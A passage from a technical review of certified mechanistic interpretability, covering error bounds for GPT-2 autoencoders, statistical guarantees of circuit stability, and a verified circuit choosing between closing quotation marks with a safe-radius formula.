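In layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified error of the autoencoder was below 1 in every coordinate, about as large as the changes that altered sentences cause in the model's activations. Both the certified error and the errors found by attacks grew in later layers, so the growth isn't only due to loose bounds. Retraining the autoencoder for layer 6 with verification in mind cut the certified error by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest.

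The verifiers cannot yet propagate a region through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff build a new region at each layer from activations on altered sentences. Some sentences covered by the original region may produce activations outside the regions built at later layers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) propagate regions through transformer blocks in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, but their certificates are about attention, such as whether a head keeps attending most to the same tokens.

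*Certified Circuits* gives a statistical guarantee of circuit stability for GPT-2 Small and three image classifiers. The method searches for a circuit on 1,000 random subsets of the data and keeps only the components that almost every search selects. With 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing a limited number of examples would not change the selection. In the standard setting for images, the limit is one example. A circuit can be stable in this sense and still describe the network poorly.

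In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proves a complete circuit in a model the size of GPT-2, but only after training the model with components that are easier to verify, removing its normalization layers, and replacing the relevant attention heads with short programs. The circuit has three connections and chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. It gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.

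That part of the proof is an exhaustive check, but Somani also covers a continuous region around the final activations. Since the last step is linear, the exact safe radius for a prompt is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{score of the right mark} - \text{score of the wrong mark}}{\sum_i |u_i - v_i|}$$

where u and v are the output weights for the two marks. The smallest radius over all the prompts was 0.015, so no change of up to 0.01 in each final activation can alter the answer.

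Somani applied the same approach to choosing between square and curly closing brackets, a task that requires essentially the same algorithm. The only circuit that was right on every prompt contained all 144 of the model's attention heads.
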